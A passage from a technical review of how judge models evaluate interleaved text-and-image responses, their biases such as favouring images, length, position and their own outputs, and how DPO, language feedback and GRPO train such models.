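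Zhou and colleagues tested IntJudge on 4,320 pairs and reported its agreement with people in three ways. The first column below counts a tie as a choice for the response the annotator leaned toward, the second treats a tie as a third possible verdict, and the last leaves ties out.

| Judge | Leaning counts (%) | Tie as a verdict (%) | Ties left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntJudge | 82.4 | 66.5 | 91.1 |
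| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 51.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 61.6 | 32.8 | 80.8 |
| Random choice | 49.8 | 32.6 | 50.0 |

The untrained model's score depends heavily on how ties are treated. It is no better than chance in the second column but beats GPT-4o in the third, probably because it labelled most pairs as ties and picked a winner only in the obvious cases. IntJudge has the highest agreement under all three rules. In the first column, its agreement was 84.1% for systems it had trained on and 80.8% for the others, so it did not simply memorise the style of particular systems.

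Many of the OpenING pairs were easy to judge, however. They compare answers from ten systems and human reference answers, and people's preferences were lopsided. The weakest system, GILL, won only 26% of its comparisons. NExT-GPT left out the images in 44% of its answers, and MiniGPT-5 left out the text in 27%. When an answer lacks text or images, a judge can decide the comparison without checking whether the two fit together. None of the pairs compares two answers from the same model.

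SynJudge scores one answer at a time. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A High Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation*, introduced it in June 2025 with InterSyn, a set of 1.8 million automatically generated questions and illustrated answers plus 50,000 longer dialogues. Feng and colleagues presented both at the ICLR conference in 2026. SynJudge gives four scores from 0 to 5:

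- Text content completeness is how fully and accurately the text answers the question.
- Image content completeness is whether the picture shows the objects or scenes the user asked for.
- Image quality covers appearance, distortion and resolution.
- Image-text synergy is how well text and picture complement each other. The score falls if they are unrelated, and also if the text merely describes the picture.

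Ten experts scored 48,000 answers from a range of systems. Several experts scored each answer and discussed their differences until they agreed on one set of scores. Feng and colleagues trained SynJudge from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 38,400 of these answers and tested it on the other 9,600. Its scores were within one point of the experts' 95.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o and 87.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before this training. For synergy, the root mean squared error was 0.67 points for SynJudge and 1.18 for GPT-4o.

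A tolerance of one point is generous on a scale from 0 to 5. Experts gave the answers from GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 an average of 4.05 for text completeness, with a variance of 0.37. A judge that gave every one of these answers a 4 would have a mean squared error of about 0.37. Since an error of two or more points has a square of at least 4, at most 0.37/4, or about 9%, of its scores could be that far off. It would therefore be within one point at least 90% of the time, compared with 99% for SynJudge on answers from this system.

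The same comparison gives a rough idea of how well SynJudge separates good answers from bad ones when they come from a single system. The judge that always gives a 4 would have a root mean squared error of about 0.61, compared with about 0.50 for SynJudge. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest SynJudge has a modest advantage. Much of its overall success may come from telling strong systems from weak ones, which is also the easier part of MMRB2.

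### Why 95%, 82% and 76% are not a ranking

SynJudge's 95.4%, IntJudge's 82.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% come from three different tests. GPT-4o took all of them, and its scores show how far the tests differ:

| | MMRB2, interleaved | OpenING | InterSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1,000 selected pairs | 4,320 pairs | 9,600 single answers |
| What people gave | A choice | A choice or a leaning | Four scores from 0 to 5 |
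| What counts as agreement | The same choice | The same choice | A score within one point |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 71.1% | 86.5% |

GPT-4o scores 25 points higher on the last test than on the first, with no change in its ability except any effect of different instructions. MMRB2 removed the easy pairs and uses systems of similar strength, while OpenING kept its lopsided comparisons. In InterSyn, judges score each answer instead of comparing answers. If experts give two answers 4 and 3, and a judge gives them 3 and 4, both of the judge's scores are within one point of the experts' scores, but the judge has ranked the answers in the wrong order.

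InterSyn and OpenING also differ in content. InterSyn's questions mostly ask for an explanation and one picture, and none of SynJudge's four scores compares pictures with each other, so it could miss a paella pan that turns into a casserole from one picture to the next. OpenING's reference answers have up to ten steps, and its annotators considered consistency across steps, so IntJudge had a better chance of learning about such faults.

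Both judges were built on models with about 7 billion parameters, so they could be used in training with relatively little compute if their accuracy held up. Running them on MMRB2's interleaved pairs would allow a direct comparison with Gemini 3 Pro. IntJudge could be tested without changes, but SynJudge would need a rule for combining its four scores, with the weights fixed on other data. Results on the same-system pairs would show whether either judge can identify the better of two responses from the same model.

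## Biases of multimodal language models as judges

A judge's random errors partly average out over many comparisons, but if its errors favour one kind of response, a model trained on its judgements learns to produce that kind. An overall accuracy of 76% doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes.

### A bonus for including an image

In MMRB2's reasoning task, some answers contain only text and others also contain images, such as sketches made while solving the problem. All three annotators had to judge the better answer and its reasoning correct, so an image alone should not decide the comparison. But Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5 chose the better answer 88.2% of the time when only that answer contained an image, and 38.9% of the time when only the worse answer had one.

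The size of this bias can be estimated with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the score difference that gives a probability p in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the better answer leads by q for its quality, and an image adds a bonus b to whichever answer contains it:

- If the better answer has the image, q + b = ln(0.882/0.118) = 2.01.
- If the worse answer has the image, q − b = ln(0.389/0.611) = −0.45.

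This gives q = 0.78 and b = 1.23. The table shows the same calculation for other judges, with the benchmark's two types of pair (wrong answers and faulty reasoning) weighted by the number of pairs of each type.

| Judge | Right when the better answer has the image (%) | Right when the worse answer has it (%) | Quality, q | Image bonus, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 12.4 | −0.11 | 1.85 |
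| GPT-5 | 88.2 | 38.9 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6 | 52.9 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4 | 70.3 | 1.35 | 0.49 |

GPT-4.1 chose between answers almost entirely by whether they had an image. Gemini 3 Pro's gap is about 16 points. The 17.9 given in the paper's text is the gap for faulty reasoning alone.

The calculation assumes that the difference in quality, q, is the same in both directions and that an image always adds the same bonus. These assumptions can be checked on pairs where both answers have images or neither does, because the bonus cancels and only q remains. For Gemini 3 Pro, q predicts 79% accuracy on such pairs, and the measured accuracy is 81% with images and 80% without. For GPT-5, q predicts 69%, but the measured accuracy is 68% with images and 79% without, so the calculation fits GPT-5 less well. The bonus may also include the effects of other features of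 the answers with images, since agents with drawing tools probably wrote many of them.

If two answers were equally good, GPT-5 would choose the one with an image 77% of the time. A text-only answer would need a quality lead about 1.6 times the typical lead in these pairs to have an even chance. A model trained on these judgments would learn to add images even when they don't help, such as when a cook only asks how long a paella should rest. Once every candidate has an image, the bonus no longer separates them, unless a second image increases it, which Hu and colleagues did not test. The bias therefore matters most when the model is choosing whether to illustrate an answer at all. The figure of 1.23 comes from reasoning answers and can't be carried over to requests for illustrated recipes, where an image may be a real advantage.

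### Judges that ignore part of the input

A judge can also give too little weight to an image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models for what it calls compositional bias, a judge's failure to combine the question, the image and the response. The models scored text answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 10, then scored the same answers again after the question or the image was altered.

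Some alterations should lower the score because the answer no longer fits or the judge can no longer check it. For these, the measure is the fall in score divided by the largest possible fall, so a drop from 9 to 5 gives 4/8, or 0.5. Other alterations should not change the score. For these, the measure is 1 minus the ratio of the change to the largest possible change, so a move from 9 to 8 gives 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. The best result on both measures is 1.

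| Alteration | Score should | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average of all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Fall | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| No question | Fall | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Black image and no question | Fall | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated question | Fall | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated image | Fall | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Caption of the image added to the question | Stay the same | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
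| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | Stay the same | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Image rotated, recoloured or similar | Stay the same | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Words from the question printed on the image | Stay the same | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Nearly all judges penalized an answer to the wrong question, but many did not penalize an answer about the wrong image. In one case, the question required figures from a financial report, which Lee and colleagues replaced with a picture of elephants. The judge noted that the picture was unrelated but assessed only whether the answer's arithmetic was consistent. Judges could also fail to penalize an illustrated recipe with the wrong photographs, although the researchers did not test answers that contain images.

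A judge may have no sensible score to give when the image is missing, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges with the option to abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained on 17% of the samples. Its overall result on the rest was 0.595, close to the original 0.612, so forcing judges to score every sample does not explain most of the problem.

The small shortfalls in the last four rows are harder to interpret. GPT-5.1's scores for identical input had a variance of 0.6 between runs, which would make two scores differ by almost a point on average, so much of its shortfall could be random. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically as a judge, barely varied between runs but still reached only 0.82 when the question included a caption, so the caption affected its scores.

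Audio judges can also rely too heavily on text. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave six judges recordings of emotional speech with a text description that named the wrong emotion. Five of the six identified the emotion correctly at most 10% of the time. When the description instead named the wrong language, four judges almost always ignored it, and all four could identify the language from the sound alone. A judge seems more likely to follow misleading text when it cannot easily check the text against the recording.

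### Length and persuasive text

Lee and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer padded answers. They lengthened 200 answers without adding meaning, and five judges compared each longer version with the original in both orders. Padding misled the judges more than the order did, and some judges strongly preferred the longer versions.

The evidence on length bias in text-only judges is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B clearly favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people rated two responses as tied and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. Length bias therefore depends on the judge and the test, and a developer can't assume that newer models are free of it.

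People also tend to prefer longer responses, so not all of model judges' preference for them is an error. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias in spoken dialogue of 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in people. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that when people had rated two spoken answers as equally good, every judge they tested favoured the longer one. Broukhim and colleagues found that listeners can hear extra detail as filler where readers see thoroughness, so this bias could be a particular problem for speech.

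Text can also change how a judge assesses an image. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and added an explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links this reliance on text to a preference for answers that contain more information. In a mixed response, a judge might overlook the prawns in a photograph because the sentence beside it confidently describes soft, golden peppers.

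### Position

Position bias is a preference for the first or second response regardless of content. Park and colleagues measured it by playing each pair of clips in both orders. A judge that picks the same position both times has chosen a different clip each time. The table shows two of their tests, in which they joined each pair into one recording.

| Judge | Clean or noisy: same slot (%) | Clean or noisy: right (%) | More natural speech: same slot (%) | More natural speech: right (%) |
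|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 98 | 42 | 69 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 38 | 26 | 55 | 58 |
| GPT-Audio | 97 | 51 | 76 | 52 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Qwen3-Omni-Thinking always picked the clip in the same position, so its verdicts contained no information about the clips. Giving GPT-Audio the clips as separate files reduced its position bias on both tests but did not make it more accurate.

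Judges also differ in which position they favour. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni consistently favoured the first clip. SpeechJudge, a model trained to assess how natural speech sounds, favoured the second, and its accuracy changed by an average of 29.4 points depending on whether the correct clip came first or second.

Manakul and colleagues found that position bias grows as the two clips become closer in quality. This is a serious drawback when training on similar attempts by one model.

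### Preference for a judge's own outputs

A judge may rate its own outputs highly because it favours them or because they are better. Lee and colleagues found that judges tended to score their own answers more favourably, but their comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that separates them more directly. Twelve models each captioned the same 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, which gave about 1.3 million scores.

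Let s(i, j) be the average score that judge j gives to captions by model i. The researchers standardized these averages twice:

1. For each judge, they subtracted its mean over all models and divided by its standard deviation. This removes differences in how generous the judges are.
2. For each model's captions, they did the same across the twelve judges. This removes the quality on which the judges broadly agree.

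A positive result means that a model rates its own captions more highly than the other judges do, after both adjustments. All twelve models had positive results in both settings. If each sign were a coin toss, all twelve would be positive in a given setting about once in 4,000 times. With reference captions, InternVL2.5-8B had the highest result, 3.02, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.64 and GPT-4o had 0.55. The highest possible value with twelve judges is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B was almost the only judge to rate its captions so highly.

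These numbers do not measure how many points a judge adds to its own captions. If the judges agree closely, even a tiny difference can give a high result. The method also uses the judges' shared view as the standard for quality, so if all twelve overrated long captions, it would count length as quality.

Judges also favoured related models. The four models based on Qwen gave one another above-average ratings in 9 of 12 cases. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of its design or training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, but their developers disclose too little to establish why.

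These results cover only captions, though a judge could have the same preference for the text in a mixed response. The preference would matter most when the judge compares different systems and one of them is the judge model itself or a related model. If both responses come from the same model, a general preference for that model cancels out. But Koyama and colleagues suggest that judges favour text they would have been likely to generate. If so, a judge could still prefer whichever of the two responses it would have been more likely to generate.

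### How judges fare with different media

*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges across 15 combinations of input and output media. The response is text about text, images, video or audio in five combinations, and a generated image, video or audio clip in the other ten. Four models responded to each of 1,500 requests, and people compared 3,000 pairs of responses. Each response has only one output medium, so the study tested how judges assess the separate parts of a mixed response, but not how they assess the combination.

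The judges either reasoned in general terms before giving a verdict or first worked through a checklist written for the request. The table shows how often they matched people's choices, with a tie as a third possible verdict.

| Judge | Text (%) | Text, with checklist (%) | Generated media (%) | Generated media, with checklist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5 | 70.6 | 54.7 | 53.8 |
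| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 50.2 |
| Majority of five judges | 62.2 | 66.6 | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The judges were better at text, and Pu and colleagues report that agreement with people falls further for video and audio. Agreement also depends on the task. With checklists, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 90% of edited videos but only 33% of soundtracks generated for a video. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the gaps may have narrowed since.

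### What each remedy leaves in place

For music, Ma and colleagues discarded verdicts that changed when the order of the two responses was swapped. This removes the direct effect of position but can eliminate a lot of data. On natural speech, Gemini 3 Flash picked the same slot in both orders for 42% of pairs. Half of those verdicts were right by chance, which contributed 21 percentage points to its 69% accuracy. The other 48 points came from the 58% of pairs where it picked the same response in both orders, so it was right on about 83% of those.

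A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct made the same choice in both orders for 62% of the pairs of clean and noisy clips, but by the same calculation it chose the clean clip in only about 11% of them. Swapping the order also doesn't remove preferences for images, length or a judge's own style, because these features move with the response. Hu and colleagues found the image bias even though every judge saw each pair in both orders.

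**Using several judges** helps when their biases differ. Koyama and colleagues combined five models, with weights fitted to human ratings of captions. Without reference captions, InternVL2.5-8B's result was 3.03, while the combined judge's result for the same captions was only 0.34. The combined judge's correlation with human ratings was about the same as GPT-4o's on one test and slightly lower on another. It also overcorrected in one case, rating LLaVA-OneVision's captions lower than the other judges did.

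A majority vote among judges can strengthen a bias they share. Of the 15 judges in MMRB2's reasoning task, 14 favoured answers with images. When the text-only answer was better, GPT-5 chose it 38.9% of the time. If three independent judges each had that chance of choosing it, their majority would do so only 34% of the time. In Pu and colleagues' study, a majority vote among five judges barely beat the best single judge without checklists, and did worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro with them.

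The judges on a panel can also each assess a different aspect of an answer. Manakul and colleagues had one model judge the words, expression and sound quality of spoken answers in three separate calls, then took a majority vote. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the correlation with people's ranking of 13 systems from 0.85 to 0.91. However, ranking systems is easier than choosing between two answers, and the three calls share the same model's weaknesses.

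**Rubrics and checklists** can direct a judge to parts of the input it would otherwise neglect. When Lee and colleagues told judges to inspect the question, image and response in turn, the overall result rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for one Qwen3-VL model and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini. But the judges' scores became less stable under changes that should not have mattered.

Pu and colleagues' checklists helped Gemini 1.5 Pro with text, but GPT-4o's agreement on images generated from text fell from 52.5% to 10.5%. They found that GPT-4o invented details and confused the request with the responses, and that judges often called a tie when a criterion suited the medium poorly, such as coherence for a generated sound. A checklist therefore needs testing with the judge that will use it. Hu and colleagues found the image bias even though their prompts included detailed criteria.

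Taking more votes from the same judge does not remove its consistent biases, and on MMRB2 it added at most 1.2 points. In Park and colleagues' test with misleading descriptions, taking the majority of five runs changed results by at most 0.8 points.

Human reviewers can detect biases that all the model judges share, but they have their own biases, including a preference for longer responses. Schroeder and colleagues found that people also tend to follow suggestions, so reviewers should make their own choice before they see the judge's verdict.

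A check for image bias needs some pairs where people prefer the answer with an image and some where they prefer the text-only one. With 50 of each, an accuracy gap between the two kinds as large as GPT-5's would be about six times its standard error. Gemini 3 Pro's gap would be about twice its standard error, so a developer would need about 200 of each to measure it with precision similar to or better than MMRB2's. With labels for the kind of answer being trained, the developer could estimate the bonus the judge gives to answers with images and subtract it from the judge's log-odds, provided the judge outputs a probability. This correction would not help the judge notice errors in the image, such as a wrong ingredient.

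## Training on preference pairs and written feedback

DPO can train a model on pairs of illustrated recipes without any change to its formula. In a token-based model such as Chameleon, each recipe is one long sequence, and its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) = Σ log(π(aₜ)/π₀(aₜ))

Here aₜ is the t-th token of response A, and its probability depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens. Chameleon uses 1,024 tokens per image, so a recipe with three images and 270 text tokens gives 3,342 terms, about 92% of them from the images.

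### What the image tokens do to the loss

Small changes in the log-probabilities of many image tokens can outweigh large changes in those of the text tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in one picture by 0.01. The sum rises by about 10. With β at 0.1, this raises the implied chance that a rater prefers this recipe from 50% to 74%. Training would have to raise the log-probability of each of the 90 text tokens in one step by 0.11 to get the same effect.

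The number of pictures in a response also affects training. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of text models, points out that DPO gives every token a weight of 1. A longer response therefore has more total weight, and a model can lower its loss by changing length instead of quality. In Chameleon, one extra picture adds almost four times as many terms as all the text in the example. If raters often prefer the recipe with more pictures, the model may learn to add pictures without drawing them any better.

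The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so training can make the preferred recipe less likely. If the log-probability of the preferred recipe falls by 20 and that of the other recipe falls by 30, the loss improves just as much as if the first had risen by 5 and the second had fallen by 5. Over 3,342 tokens, a fall of 20 is only 0.006 per token. *OSPO* (2025), a method for single images, adds an SFT term that counteracts the fall in the preferred response's probability.

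The influence of a group of terms on the model's weights depends on its gradient, the direction and size of the change that the loss produces in each weight, so a group with 92% of the terms does not necessarily have 92% of the influence. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a unified model, on pairs of text answers and separate pairs of images. Each text answer had about 30 to 100 tokens, and each image had 576. The gradients from the image pairs were 11 to 14 times as large as those from the text pairs.

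Models that answer with text and speech showed the opposite imbalance. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that text produced most of the gradient, even though speech takes a dense stream of tokens. A developer therefore has to measure the gradients, because a token count does not show which medium dominates.

### Reweighting and masking

The length correction in SimPO, a text-model method related to DPO, does not help with this problem. It divides each response's sum by its number of tokens, so that long responses no longer carry more weight than short ones. But this shrinks every term in the recipe equally, and images still supply 92% of the terms. To give text and images equal total weight, a developer would have to count each text token about 11 times as much as each image token.

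Rao and Rachuri tried a similar correction between tasks. Training on text pairs alone raised Janus-Pro's score for answers about images from 2.49 to 2.75, on a scale from 0 to 6. Adding the image pairs with equal weight cancelled the gain. Weighting the text pairs at 92% and the image pairs at 8%, based on their lengths, gave 2.53. They conclude that balancing protects understanding, but the gain of 0.04 over the starting score is smaller than the standard error, and most of the improvement from text pairs alone was lost.

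Some developers of speech models leave one medium out of the preference loss. StepFun's *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes a spoken assistant that alternates 10 text tokens with 15 audio tokens. After DPO on all tokens, the text and audio no longer matched in some answers, so the team removed the audio tokens from the loss. It still gave the DPO-trained version only one-eleventh of the weight when it averaged three versions into the final model.

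The *WavAlign* experiments measured the difference on VITA-Audio, which also alternates between text and speech. GPT-4o scored the text answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro the expressiveness of the speech:

| DPO applied to | Text answers (OpenAudioBench) | Expressive speech (VStyle) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| All tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| Text tokens only | 54.4 | 2.56 |

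DPO on all tokens damaged both the text and the speech. GRPO on all tokens left the text score at 55.4, so updating the speech tokens is not harmful in itself. Text-only DPO avoided the damage but did not improve either average. It raised a score for following precise instructions from 26.2 to 32.8, while a safety score fell from 94.1 to 71.3.

Leaving the image tokens out of the loss would work less well for an illustrated recipe, because the text determines less of the content than it does in a spoken answer. A recipe can be rejected in a comparison because of the prawns in its photograph, but without image terms, the loss would not directly train the model in what to draw.

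For single images, some methods apply finer weighting. *OSPO* puts more weight on tokens that show the objects in the prompt, and *ToPO* (2026) puts more on the regions and generation steps where two images differ. For a recipe, a similar method could focus on the prawns rather than the rest of the photograph.

Models such as BAGEL, which generate pictures with a flow component, have no generated picture tokens to count. Diffusion-DPO, a common adaptation of DPO for image generators that start from noise, replaces a picture's log-probability with a measure of how well the model predicts the noise in it. Prediction errors and log-probabilities are on different scales, so the balance between text and pictures in a mixed response would depend on a constant the developer chooses.

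### Turning critiques into preference pairs

A preference label does not tell the model how to improve the losing recipe. Ji and colleagues used the written feedback in align-anything-200k for this, in a method they call learning from language feedback:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the critiques. Given a prompt and a response, this feedback model learns to write a critique with suggestions.
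2. The original model answers a new prompt.
3. The feedback model criticises the answer.
4. The original model answers again, with the suggestions added to the prompt.
5. The revised answer and the first answer become a preference pair, with the revised one as the winner.

The pairs are then used for DPO or to train a reward model for PPO. Training uses the original prompt without the suggestions, so the model has to learn to produce the better answer unaided.

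To test whether revision helps, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o compare first and revised answers. For mixed responses, the revised answer won 67.2% of the time. It won only 41.8% of the time when the untrained Chameleon wrote the feedback, so the feedback model needed the training on critiques. But if GPT-4o was right and ties were rare, about a third of the automatically labeled pairs still had the worse answer marked as the winner. Ji and colleagues describe no step that removes such pairs.

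The method could also reward following the feedback more than meeting the user's needs. Suppose a cook asks how long a paella should rest, and the feedback model suggests a fuller explanation and a picture. The revised answer includes both and is automatically labeled as preferred, although the cook wanted only a number. If the feedback model often suggests more detail, the pairs train the model to write longer answers regardless of the question. GPT-4o helped write the original feedback and also judged the revised answers, so any bias it has could carry through the whole process unnoticed. Asking people to compare the two answers without seeing the feedback would show how often they don't prefer the revised one.

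In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern, that a generator may learn only to follow feedback while the evaluator does the reasoning. They trained a generator and a critic together on 39,369 pairs, of which 30,000 came from Align-Anything. Both models first judge a pair that people have labelled. The generator tries to improve on the human-preferred answer only if it and the revised critic both choose that answer. The critic then compares the new answer with the old one, without being told which is which, and its choice sets the reward.

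The human label filters out cases where the critic misjudges the original pair, but nobody checks the critic's verdict on the new answer. On average, the method beat the alternatives that Zou and colleagues tested, including DPO. The generators had 4 and 8 billion parameters and produced only text.

### Results on text, images and mixed responses

Ji and colleagues compared ordinary preference pairs with an equal number of pairs made from feedback. Chameleon-7B produced the images and mixed responses, and other models produced the text. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

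| Output | Test | Before | DPO | DPO + feedback | PPO | PPO + feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | LLaVA-Bench, 7B model | 90.0 | 88.2 | 97.4 | 92.7 | 98.8 |
| Text | LLaVA-Bench, 13B model | 90.5 | 98.4 | 100.3 | 95.6 | 100.6 |
| Text | MIA-Bench, 7B model | 61.2 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 70.9 | 72.6 |
| Text | MIA-Bench, 13B model | 70.3 | 70.7 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| Text | Video-ChatGPT | 3.01 | 3.03 | 3.29 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
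| Text | AIR-Bench (audio) | 6.61 | 6.64 | 6.71 | 6.49 | 6.63 |
| Image | ImageReward | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.46 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Image | HPS v2 | 25.19 | 25.56 | 25.62 | 25.56 | 25.71 |
| Mixed | InterleavedBench | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.78 |

Training with written feedback gave better results than training on ordinary preference pairs in all 18 comparisons. The gains were clearest for text answers about images and smaller for generated images. Reward models scored the generated images, so those results don't show that people liked the images better.

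For text, the two sets of pairs also differ in the source of their answers. The ordinary pairs contain answers from several models, including GPT-4o, while the feedback pairs contain the trained model's own answers. Training a model on its own answers may account for some of the gain, as it may have when UnifiedReward's pairs outperformed a much larger set of human choices. The mixed route is a fairer test because Chameleon generated the answers in both sets.

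InterleavedBench, by Liu and colleagues, uses a GPT-4o judge to score five aspects of an answer from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means that the text or images are missing, and 1 is the lowest score for a complete answer. The best result was 1.78, which is close to the bottom of the scale.

An answer without images gets 0 on three of the five aspects. If a quarter of Chameleon's answers had no images before training and training led it to add the worst possible ones, the average score would rise by 0.15, the entire gain from PPO with feedback, with no improvement in the text. Ji and colleagues do not report how often images were missing, so the gain may reflect more complete answers, better ones or both.

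They also give no error estimates. InterleavedBench has 815 prompts. If they used all of them and scores vary by about one point between answers, the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 0.05. DPO's gains of 0.02 and 0.07 could then easily be chance. The fall of 0.28 with ordinary PPO and the rise of 0.15 with feedback probably exceed the test's noise, but a second training run could give different results.

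The training settings also limit what the experiment covers. Sequences could be at most 4,096 tokens long, which four Chameleon images would fill. If the limit includes the prompt, as is usual, a user's photograph and three generated images would leave no room for text.

### The 5.83-fold improvement

Ji and colleagues write that learning from language feedback achieves "an average 5.83 times improvement" over ordinary preference training. This appears to be a ratio of gains rather than of scores, since none of the scores rose nearly that much. On InterleavedBench, for example, DPO gained 0.07 with feedback and 0.02 without, a ratio of 3.5.

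Such ratios become very large when the gain from ordinary training is close to zero. On Video-ChatGPT, the gains from DPO were 0.28 and 0.02, a ratio of 14. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, the true ratio could be between about 9 and 28. In three other comparisons, ordinary training made the model worse, so the ratio is negative and isn't meaningful.

The remaining 15 ratios have an average of 3.7 and a median of 2.0. Two of them, 14 and 13.4, make up half of the total. The average is 5.0 for DPO alone and 2.1 for PPO. None of these figures matches 5.83, and the paper gives no formula. A fairer summary is that the gain was about twice that of ordinary training where ordinary training helped at all, and this applies mostly to text answers about images.

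A better argument for written feedback is that it needs less annotation. Ji and colleagues trained the feedback model on a quarter as many critiques as there were ordinary labels, and the resulting pairs still gave better results in DPO than the ordinary pairs.

### Preference pairs for newer unified models

In *HermesFlow*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs to improve both image understanding and image generation in Show-o, a unified model with 1.3 billion parameters. They started from 5,000 images with captions. For each image, Show-o wrote several new captions and generated several new images from the original caption. The new caption closest in meaning to the original was preferred, and the most distant one was rejected. Show-o then answered questions about what each new image showed, and the image with the most correct answers was preferred. The method therefore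 needed no human preference labels.

Their loss, Pair-DPO, combines the two pairs. If U is the DPO margin for the captions (β times the bracket in the DPO formula) and G is the margin for the images, the loss is

L = −log sigmoid(U × G)

This formula has a serious flaw. If both margins are −1, the model favours the wrong caption and the wrong image, but the product is 1 and the loss is 0.31, the same as if both margins were 1. Training also begins with both margins at zero, where the formula gives no gradient. Yang and colleagues derive it by incorrectly treating the sum of two DPO losses as equal to this product form. Since Show-o did improve, their code probably differs from the formula, or small numerical differences got the training started.

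| Training | Recognising objects (POPE) | Broad knowledge (MMMU) | Images that match the prompt (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 27.4 | 0.53 |
| DPO on captions only | 80.8 | 27.8 | 0.58 |
| DPO on images only | 80.5 | 27.5 | 0.70 |
| Pair-DPO, one round | 81.1 | 28.0 | 0.68 |
| Pair-DPO, three rounds | 81.4 | 28.3 | 0.69 |

Image generation improved considerably, and understanding by about a point. In a study with 35 people, 58% of votes favoured the new images over those from the original Show-o. But ordinary DPO on image pairs did just as well on GenEval, and Yang and colleagues did not test the plain sum of the two losses. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from the pairs rather than the new formula.

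Rao and Rachuri found that training Janus-Pro on image pairs alone did not make its pictures match their prompts any better. The loss stayed at 0.691, barely below the 0.693 of an untrained model. They suspect the image tokens are the cause, because the quality of a picture depends on all 576 together and any single token carries little information about it.

However, Show-o also uses discrete image tokens, although it refines many at once instead of producing them one by one. Chameleon produces them one by one and still gained slightly on both image tests. Rao and Rachuri used at most 288 image pairs and a learning rate one-twentieth of that in *HermesFlow*. Their learning rate was high enough for their text pairs, so images do seem harder to learn from, but the experiment is too small to rule out DPO for this kind of model.

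Both studies trained on single captions, answers or images, so neither shows whether preference pairs can teach a newer model to keep the same pan throughout a recipe. The large recent gains on interleaved responses came from other methods. Chen and colleagues' *UniWeaver* used supervised fine-tuning on worked plans, and Yu and colleagues' *IntReal* used fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

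## Reinforcement learning on whole mixed responses

DPO learns from pairs that a developer has already collected. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new illustrated recipes throughout training, and a reward model, judge or program scores each one. The feedback therefore covers the model's current mistakes, such as a pan that changes shape halfway through a recipe. Most reinforcement learning work on text with images uses GRPO or a variant.

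### One advantage for every token and image step

A token model such as Chameleon can use GRPO unchanged, because it already calculates a probability for every image token. BAGEL's flow component does not. Once it has its starting noise, it follows a fixed path to the finished picture, so there are no alternative steps for training to make more or less likely. Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method for image generators, adds a little random noise at each step. The next state x then varies around the state μ that the model predicts, and the ratio of its new probability to its old one is easy to calculate:

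ratio = exp( [‖x − μ_old‖² − ‖x − μ_new‖²] / 2s² )

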